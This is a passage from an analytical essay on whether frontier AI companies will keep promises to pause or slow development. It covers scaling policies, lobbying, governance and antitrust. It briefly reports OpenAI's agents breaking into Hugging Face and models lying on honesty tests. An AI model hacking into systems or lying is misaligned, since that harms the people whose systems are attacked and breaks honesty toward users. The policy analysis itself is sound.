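| Meta | Muse Wonder (October), Muse Ember (by early November) | None |

Four companies released at least 11 models in 12 weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth in seven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, an agent built for security work, on 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than four months earlier.

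The size of the improvements is a better measure than the number of releases, because some of these models are smaller or cheaper versions of others. Carbon came two weeks after Argon, and Mowshowitz thought it looked like a large leap. On 29 November, the day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves AI, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress.

Work inside the companies was not obviously slower either. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace in a year applies to well-specified tasks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It draws on about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, more than half of which came after Amodei's essay. Because METR compared the pace with the previous year's, Anthropic could have slowed slightly in September and still produced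 this result, but it probably could not have if it had slowed sharply.

The field therefore showed no sign of slowing by early December. A defender of the September endorsements can reply that 12 weeks is too short to judge, which is partly right. Companies had probably begun training most of the autumn's models before September, so a decision to train more slowly would show up only in later ones. Releases might also have come faster without the endorsements. OpenAI would have had GPT-6.1 Astra on sale in October, and Anthropic would have started its next pretraining run in November.

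The models due in 2027 will be a fairer test of what companies will give up for safety. Anthropic's next model should arrive at least six weeks later than it otherwise would, unless the company makes up the time elsewhere. Google and Meta have not announced any delay to theirs.

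## Do written promises to stop hold?

Companies decided on most of these delays when they already faced a danger. Several have also promised, sometimes years ahead, to stop or hold back if AI ever became dangerous enough. Such promises are hard to keep because a company has to act on them when it has the most to lose by stopping, well after it made them.

Anthropic's revenue was roughly $100 million a year at the end of 2023, a few months after it first promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. By August 2026 it was more than $65 billion a year. If a pause costs a tenth of a year's revenue, this one would have cost roughly $10 million at the end of 2023 and more than $6.5 billion in August 2026. Scaling policies tend to call for a pause after it has become expensive, because they require one when a model gains some dangerous ability, and a model that capable is usually also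 the most valuable one the company has made.

### What makes a promise binding

The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people can make promises and threats that others will believe, pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that one of a corporation's legal privileges is the right to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have little reason to trust its promise to repay.

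In the 1980s he described a clinic in Denver that treated people addicted to cocaine. A patient could write a letter confessing to his drug use and leave it with the clinic, which then tested him at random. If a test came back positive, the clinic mailed the letter. A doctor might address his letter to the state board that could take away his license. This is a commitment device, which makes a promise harder to break or adds a penalty for breaking it.

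The doctor's promise binds him for four reasons:

1. It has a clear trigger, because a test is either positive or negative.
2. An outside judge, the laboratory, decides whether he has broken it.
3. He pays a heavy penalty if he has.
4. He can't rewrite the promise alone, as long as the clinic refuses to give the letter back.

A company may voluntarily keep a promise that lacks these features, but outsiders can't count on it. Suppose a company would lose $1 billion from damaged trust if someone proved that it had broken a promise to pause, and there is a 50% chance that anyone could prove it. The expected penalty is $500 million, which is more than enough to enforce a pause that costs $10 million but far too little to enforce one that costs $6.5 billion.

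A binding promise also holds when there is a good reason to break it, and this drawback matters more to an AI company than to the doctor. He can be confident that he will never have a good reason to relapse, but a company may later have a good reason to continue development, for example if a pause would only let a more careless rival take the lead. The company may sensibly want an exception for such cases, but the promise is worth much less if the company alone decides when the exception applies.

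### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the most drastic promise any frontier company has published. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would turn into a race with no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. It planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

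OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition, and in late 2026 it was still competing with all its rivals. It came closest to joining with Anthropic in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman asked about a merger and Anthropic declined.

Anthropic arguably qualifies now. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals, the company says its systems could plausibly automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. But OpenAI could reply that it is just as close itself, or that Anthropic isn't careful enough, and nobody else has the authority to decide whether Anthropic qualifies. To trigger the clause, a company in a close race would have to admit that a rival was ahead and deserved its help, and it would face no set penalty for refusing.

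### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written in response to the British government, the company singled out "our commitment to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. It called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The policy itself opened with a warning that the framework Anthropic was adopting "will evolve over time," and the company has revised it eight times since. These are the versions that matter most for pausing:

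| Version | Date | What it meant for pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | A promise to pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The same promise, but with Anthropic's own written argument that a model is far from dangerous in place of fixed tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for each safety level in advance |
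| 2.2 | May 2025 | The same promise, with a narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause alone, and delays only in situations that depend on rivals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A note that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A narrower threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic publishes redlines (copies with every change marked) for five of the eight revisions, including all four since February 2026. It lists none for version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite, so a reader has to compare the texts to see when the promise disappeared.

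In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from that May, if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would monitor the next model during pretraining. If that model became as capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training" until the security was in place. As a last resort Anthropic would delete a model's weights, and it planned to rehearse pauses. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone when it replaced these commitments with an appendix to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose commitments depend on competitors.

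Anthropic had already loosened the policy in smaller ways. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. The company said that rushing made the tests worse, which is reasonable. In May 2025 it decided that its new security standard did not have to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. That may also be right, but Anthropic was able to make the change itself, eight days before it first had to meet the standard.

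After Anthropic met the standard in May 2025, any later pause under the promise would have depended on the next safety level's safeguards, which the company never defined in detail.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. It could not tell whether its models had crossed some of its thresholds, the American government had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest standards alone. Its example of an unclear threshold was biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

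Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to drop the promise, because the 2025 policy already covered it. Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous whenever it could not show otherwise, and it did so when it adopted its current protections against biological weapons. The stronger reason is the disadvantage of stopping while others continue. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen this then.

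Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He grants that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast," or making commitments it could not later undo. He says the policy was meant to work through embarrassment, because a company that has publicly said that safe development depends on a safeguard will try hard to have it ready.

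There is some evidence that this worked. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and it had them running by May 2025. But embarrassment is a small penalty. Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, as Ortutay reports, so investors evidently did not hold the change against it.

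Mowshowitz made the harshest criticism in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks a company has to commit firmly to being physically able to pause, and that without the old rules Anthropic may not even consider pausing. He also objects that nothing now stands between a finished model and its release. That is slightly overstated, since under the current policy an officer approves relevant releases. But the full risk reports come out every three to six months, not before each launch. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep a commitment on paper that it would not follow in practice. Their argument would be easier to accept if Anthropic had admitted the constraint before outsiders spent two years treating the promise as firm.

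### The current text and the threshold Anthropic has met

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry standards are much stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It does promise to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past its threshold for automated research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It would then hold back until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
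- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

Neither of Anthropic's two promises is likely to take effect. One applies only when no rival is about to catch up, but American companies are only a few months apart, so some rival nearly always will be. The other lapses if even one competitor is careless. The promises cover the situations in which caution would put Anthropic at the least disadvantage. For the situation that people worry about most, a close race that includes a reckless competitor, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing."

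The threshold for automated research has also been hard to judge. To meet it, Anthropic only has to expect a doubling of pace, which its policy calls dramatic acceleration. In August 2026 the company reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. As an outside reviewer, METR has access to confidential data and can disagree in public, but it cannot force the company to act.

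On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Under the 2025 policy, meeting a very similar threshold would have required, at a minimum, security good enough to stop governments from stealing its models. Anthropic probably did not have such security, since its roadmap sets July 2027 as the target for making its internal systems much more secure. It had dropped the promise less than nine months before it would probably have had to keep it.

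The current policy calls for closer monitoring, more security research and outside review when the threshold is met, but no pause. Zinner notes that the company was still "evaluating the implications." Twenty days later Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining, which no clause required. This was Anthropic's clearest sacrifice of training time, and it came after the company had stopped promising to make one. Its leaders deserve credit for the delay, but because it is voluntary, they can end it whenever they like.

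### Ways out at other companies

The first version of OpenAI's scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, was released in December 2023 and ruled out further development of any model that still posed a "Critical" risk after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

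Having to admit the change is a useful restraint because retreating quietly would be easier. But the clause lets the least careful developer lower everyone else's standards, and companies wrote these policies to prevent that. OpenAI also keeps control of its rule about Critical models. The 2025 version required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The rule may have contributed to OpenAI's pause in summer 2026, but the company itself decided which safeguards were adequate before it released Astra, its first Critical model.

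In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind envisaged pausing development or deployment if a model neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" certain catastrophes if it could not reduce the risk. That promise might not apply if a rival had already released a model that gave the same help, because Meta's model would no longer be unique in providing it.

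xAI set unusually clear triggers in August 2025, including a limit on how often Grok could lie on a public test of honesty. The limit was half the time. An inspector could check that easily, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, so a clear trigger is not much use if a company sets it where almost nothing will trip it.

### How well companies keep the promises they make

In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published a study of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

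A zero means that a company disclosed nothing that counted, so some of the 11 may have had good security without disclosing it. The scores are therefore better evidence of openness than of conduct. But none of the eight commitments required anyone to slow down, and companies that fail to report on easy promises give outsiders little reason to trust them with harder ones.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. The 16 companies that first signed promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. xAI had only a draft by the February deadline, and then missed its own deadline for revising it.

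Many of the frameworks are weak. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded all 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best feature of every framework would have scored only 52%. One of the main gaps was that companies had not specified which capabilities would make them pause.

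Nobody has yet seen a hard test of the promise not to build a model, because no company has announced that it could not keep a model's risk below the limit it had set. The nearest case is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company lost little by cancelling it.

California law now gives these promises some outside enforcement. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earns that much about every eight minutes. The company can also still rewrite its framework on its own, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

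A company can also choose which promises to put in the enforceable document, and it has a reason to put its most ambitious ones in a document that no court will enforce. Anthropic meets the legal requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, the weaker document that Nathan Calvin complained about.

Vague triggers weaken the law too, because even a judge with real power would first have to work out what a company had promised. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, and that this one could not.

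### Anthropic's planned framework on pace

On 19 October 2026 Anthropic added to its roadmap the goal of publishing a policy framework for the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. Its existing proposals concentrate on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous systems, but it now thinks governments may need to target the speed of development as well. It also plans to publish a proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December.

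The framework would offer options to policymakers, particularly for recursive self-improvement, and would not by itself limit what Anthropic does. The company has promised to publish a proposal or explain why it decided not to, so it could keep its promise without proposing anything. It now seems likely to publish one, since Amodei's November essay already outlines a waiting period and other limits. The framework will be more useful if it specifies what the outline leaves vague, such as how officials would measure a model's capabilities and who would decide that its safeguards had caught up.

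Anthropic has been open about its progress on the roadmap, which has been mixed. It finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards more than two months early. It moved the deadline for one set of security projects from May to September, then reported in October that it had broadly achieved them. It retired its main alignment goal while it considered a replacement.

Amodei hopes to formalize "over time" the steps Anthropic took in November. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the July version of its scaling policy was still in force, and it did not include the 14-day wait or the delay to pretraining. Until the company adds them, it can abandon either one without changing the policy.

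## Is the obstacle rivals or the company's own interests?

Companies that weaken a promise to stop usually blame competition, while their critics blame money, ambition and self-deception. The two explanations overlap, because losing to a rival also costs a company money and its leaders prestige. But they give different answers to whether a company would slow down if its rivals had to slow down too, and so they predict different behavior:

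| | If only rivals stand in the way | If the company's own interests stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules that bind everyone | It supports them | It resists them, or supports only cheap ones |
| A comfortable lead | It spends the lead on safety | It spends the lead on growth |
| People with the power to stop it | It leaves them that power | It weakens or removes them |

None of these signs is conclusive. A market leader may want strict rules because they hurt smaller competitors, and a company that honestly thinks the danger is small has no reason to want them. The test works best on companies whose leaders have warned of extinction.

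### Lobbying on state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. It applied to every large developer doing business in the state, so a company that feared only being undercut by rivals should have supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk supported the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it.

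Anthropic's position was in between. It first asked for changes, including one that stopped the state from suing a company over careless safety practices before a catastrophe happened. After legislators agreed to much of this, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though he was not certain. In November 2026 he asked Congress to let the government block a dangerous model in advance, a much stronger power than the one his company had helped to remove two years earlier.

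California's SB 53, passed in 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked him to count companies as compliant if they had already accepted similar federal or European rules. Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode AI backed the bill, said that while legislators were debating it, a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding his private messages about the bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great." OpenAI said it wanted to find out who was funding its critics, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk.

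New York's RAISE Act was weakened before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that its definitions were too broad and its fines too heavy for small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53 and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

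The companies have been more supportive of laws that require them to document their practices than of laws that could stop a release. SB 53 required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. Anthropic's endorsement of it distinguishes the company from its rivals, but is only weak evidence that it would support a law that delayed it by months.

In 2025 Congress also considered banning the enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta, among others, were urging senators to pass it, and OpenAI had already asked the White House to shield companies from state rules. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. A company worried about rivals could reasonably prefer one national law to fifty state ones, but this ban came with no national safety rules, so it would not have restrained anyone's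 competitors. The draft law that Anthropic shared with Congress in 2026 would also have overridden parts of state law, but it offered federal safety rules in exchange.

Altman's statements on regulation have changed. In May 2023 he asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. TIME reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous." He was worried about losing to China, so competition explains part of the change. But licensing would also have bound OpenAI's American rivals, which were much closer behind it than Chinese companies were.

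### Money in the 2026 elections

By early 2026 Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI investors and executives, had raised $125 million. It favors a single, light national framework over state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the committee $25 million in 2025. Brockman gave as an individual, so the donation is better evidence about him than about the company.

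Meta put $65 million into its own committees to support candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

This fits the pattern of the state laws. People who run frontier companies spend heavily against politicians who want to restrain every company at once, which suggests that competition is not the only obstacle.

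### What companies did with a lead

OpenAI has had the most comfortable lead so far, and on the whole it used that lead to grow. For most of the year after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, no rival had a model that clearly matched it. Altman said that April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, which could count as using the lead for caution. But in the same period OpenAI denied its Superalignment team most of the chips it had promised and opened a store for custom chatbots, while Altman looked for investors in a chip project that the Wall Street Journal reported might need up to $7 trillion.

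Google's handling of LaMDA looks more like a response to rivals, since it released a chatbot only after ChatGPT appeared. But its own interests also explain the change. An unreliable chatbot could have hurt its search business, and once ChatGPT was out, having no chatbot was a bigger risk.

Anthropic used part of its lead with Mythos to give defenders time to fix security flaws. This is what one would expect if rivals were the obstacle, although Anthropic kept using Mythos to develop better models.

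### Who can stop OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

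OpenAI's board probably wasn't trying to slow AI down when it fired Sam Altman, though people often remember it as a failed attempt to do so. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded that the board acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors, has said that he repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was at least part of the reason for the distrust.

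The crisis is still a guide to what would happen if a board ordered a halt. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make anyone stay and work for his successor. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman and anger at a board that wouldn't explain itself may have mattered just as much. Fear of rivals is a poor explanation for the employees' threat to leave, since they were offering to move the whole team to another company.

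A year later OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the business and appoints its directors. Those directors may consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a safety committee can stop a release. Investors' profits are no longer capped.

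*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes Altman defending this arrangement in September 2026. "We have put up with this incredibly complicated structure for a long time," he said, so that OpenAI could make decisions that weren't obviously good for its business or shareholders. He has a point about the structure's value, but OpenAI tried to get rid of its most important part and gave up the attempt under pressure from two state governments.

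### Who can stop Anthropic

Anthropic's leaders are unusually well protected from investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares. One belongs to the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, however much other stock they sell or give away. The other belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of the board. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, and the company warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

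The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from shareholder pressure. If so, Amodei can't plausibly say that shareholders would fire him for slowing down. He also has some legal protection because Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' profits against its public purpose.

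The trust is a weaker check on the founders than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four trustees are the head of a health charity, a national security expert, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. The LessWrong user loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, adds that the trust agreement is not public and one of the trust's four board seats was vacant before the listing. Trustees like these might well stop an obvious fraud, but it is less clear that they would overrule seven founders on whether a model is safe to train.

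Anthropic still has other financial reasons not to slow down. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. To pay that much, the company has to keep growing quickly, even if no shareholder can outvote its founders. Competition and self-interest are also nearly the same thing in Anthropic's core business plan. Mowshowitz reports that the plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

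The founders' personal wealth probably matters less. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth around $24 billion at $100 a share, and each has pledged to give away 80%. That would leave about $4.8 billion, and another billion would probably make little difference to them. Berkowitz seems right to describe the choice, for them and other founders, as one between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches." Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, so a desire for more stock can't have been his main reason for continuing either. Ambition is harder to rule out, because someone who pledges to give away money can still want to be the person who builds superintelligence.

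### One company lists and the other waits

Anthropic went public in November 2026, while OpenAI decided not to that year. Ma reports that in September Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of concerns about safety. OpenAI also had other reasons to wait, so the decision may not have been a sacrifice. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that the company might wait because Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. Ma also notes that SpaceX's shares had risen and then tumbled after its listing.

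Investors were also less interested in OpenAI than it had hoped. OpenAI cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and lowered the valuation it wanted, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. Altman's concern about safety may be real, but a company indifferent to safety would probably have postponed its IPO too.

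Anthropic went ahead with its share sale although it didn't urgently need the money to survive. Mowshowitz reports that it already had about $131 billion on hand and that its operations were bringing in cash. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Companies have good legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence of sincerity. It is slightly more telling that investors read the warning and bought the shares anyway.

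### Why Anthropic's shares rose

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic's shares closed 15.86% higher, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The Nasdaq index rose 1.45%. There are at least two better explanations for Anthropic's gain than investors rewarding caution.

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes much of the rise in Anthropic's share price to speculation that the company had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), a German market report, was already linking the strong share price to that rumor before American trading opened. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), published 17 minutes after trading opened, instead credits talk that November's sales had beaten expectations.

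The shares had also started rising before the announcement. After falling from an offer price of $83 into the $70s, they gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

Monday's rise added roughly $190 billion to the company's value. If the delay had knocked 2% off the price, or about $24 billion, the drop would have been impossible to distinguish from the effects of other news. The share price therefore doesn't show whether investors liked the delay, but the rise makes it unlikely that they regarded six weeks as a disaster. That weakens any claim that pressure from investors rules out a short pause, and makes this pause look like less of a sacrifice.

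### Who stays and what they come to believe

A company can become less cautious without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 employees are very worried about the technology, and each year 20% of the worried and 5% of the rest leave. If the company hired nobody, the worried would fall from 30% of the staff to about 20% in three years. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI seems to have gone through something similar. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people there who worked on the long-term safety of human-level AI had left.

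Several of them went to Anthropic, where the senior staff are reportedly the most concerned, so worry evidently doesn't drive everyone out. But Anthropic may select for people who believe a careful company should build the technology anyway. People who lose that belief, as Coxon and Zarkesh did, tend to leave, so the remaining staff can be sincerely frightened and still nearly unanimous about continuing. Outside the company, Nolan reports, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared days before the listing that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

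Motivated reasoning can also change what people believe after they join. In an experiment published in 1995, the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same papers from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, with $100,000 at stake. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both guessed what a judge had awarded. Their guesses differed by about $18,500 on average when they knew their side before reading, compared with about $7,000 when they learned it only afterwards. Those who knew their side read the evidence in its favor, even though they could earn money by guessing correctly.

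Nobody has run such an experiment on AI executives, but the existing result suggests which of their beliefs to distrust. Altman and Legg feared superhuman AI before they had a product to sell, so they probably didn't invent that fear later as an excuse. The belief that their own company is more careful than the others is much more suspect, because it justifies their jobs and most of them have judged the evidence for it while working for one of the companies being compared.

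### Which explanation fits which company

Anthropic fits the rivals explanation best. It backed SB 53, opposed the ban on state laws, funded candidates who want regulation and has asked for a law that could stop its own training runs. But it helped weaken SB 1047, and its spending on computing power gives it a strong interest in speed whatever its rivals do. Its six-week delay also weakens its usual excuse, because it showed that the company could hold back a little on its own.

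OpenAI's conduct fits the self-interest explanation until about the middle of 2026. The company opposed a law that would have bound its rivals, used its best lead over them to grow, and tried to end its nonprofit's control over it. Since the Hugging Face attack, it has paused training and canceled a model. Those steps fit the explanation less well, though both also protected its business.

**Google** is hard to classify, partly because Hassabis doesn't control its lobbying. His support for a pause that everyone joins fits the explanation that rivals are the obstacle, but Google opposed SB 1047 and reportedly lobbied for the ban on state laws. Perhaps Hassabis wants to slow down but Google doesn't.

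SpaceXAI's conduct mostly reflects its owner, Elon Musk. He supported SB 1047 while the other large developers opposed it, but in December 2025 his company sued to overturn a California law that makes developers disclose their training data. He also entered the AI race after calling for a pause, and his ambition explains that choice better than pressure from rivals does.

Meta is the worst fit for the explanation that rivals are the obstacle, since it has spent the most of its own money on politics and held back the least. But its leaders never signed the extinction statement, and Zuckerberg seems to think ordinary incentives will keep AI safe. He may be wrong, but he isn't failing to act on a fear he has expressed.

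## Can rival companies and countries make an agreement that holds?

A company that blames its rivals for the pace of development could show it is sincere by drawing up an agreement with them. The agreement would have to be legal, and each company would need a way to check that the others were keeping it. It would probably also have to include China to last more than a few months.

### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

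Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade." Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without hearing any justification. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to limit output, since competitors who all produce less can charge more.

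*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement among direct competitors to stop developing and releasing products. This looks a lot like a limit on output, so a court might never consider whether the pause made anyone safer.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defense. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." AI companies that say competition is making their technology too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

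They could reply, as Felstead notes, that the people most at risk from AI are mostly not parties to any sale, so a court might treat a closely monitored pause more leniently. The Supreme Court has also made exceptions to the per se rule. In 1984 it applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because teams can't hold a competition without agreeing on something. But it still struck down the limits, and AI companies can build models without an agreement.

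Regulators have good reason to distrust rivals who slow a technology down together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI slowdown's aim of protecting the public might not reassure regulators, since the carmakers could have claimed good motives too.

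Antitrust law is an obstacle to coordinated action, but companies are still free to slow down alone, lobby together for a law, and obey one. Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for a company that never acts by itself.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

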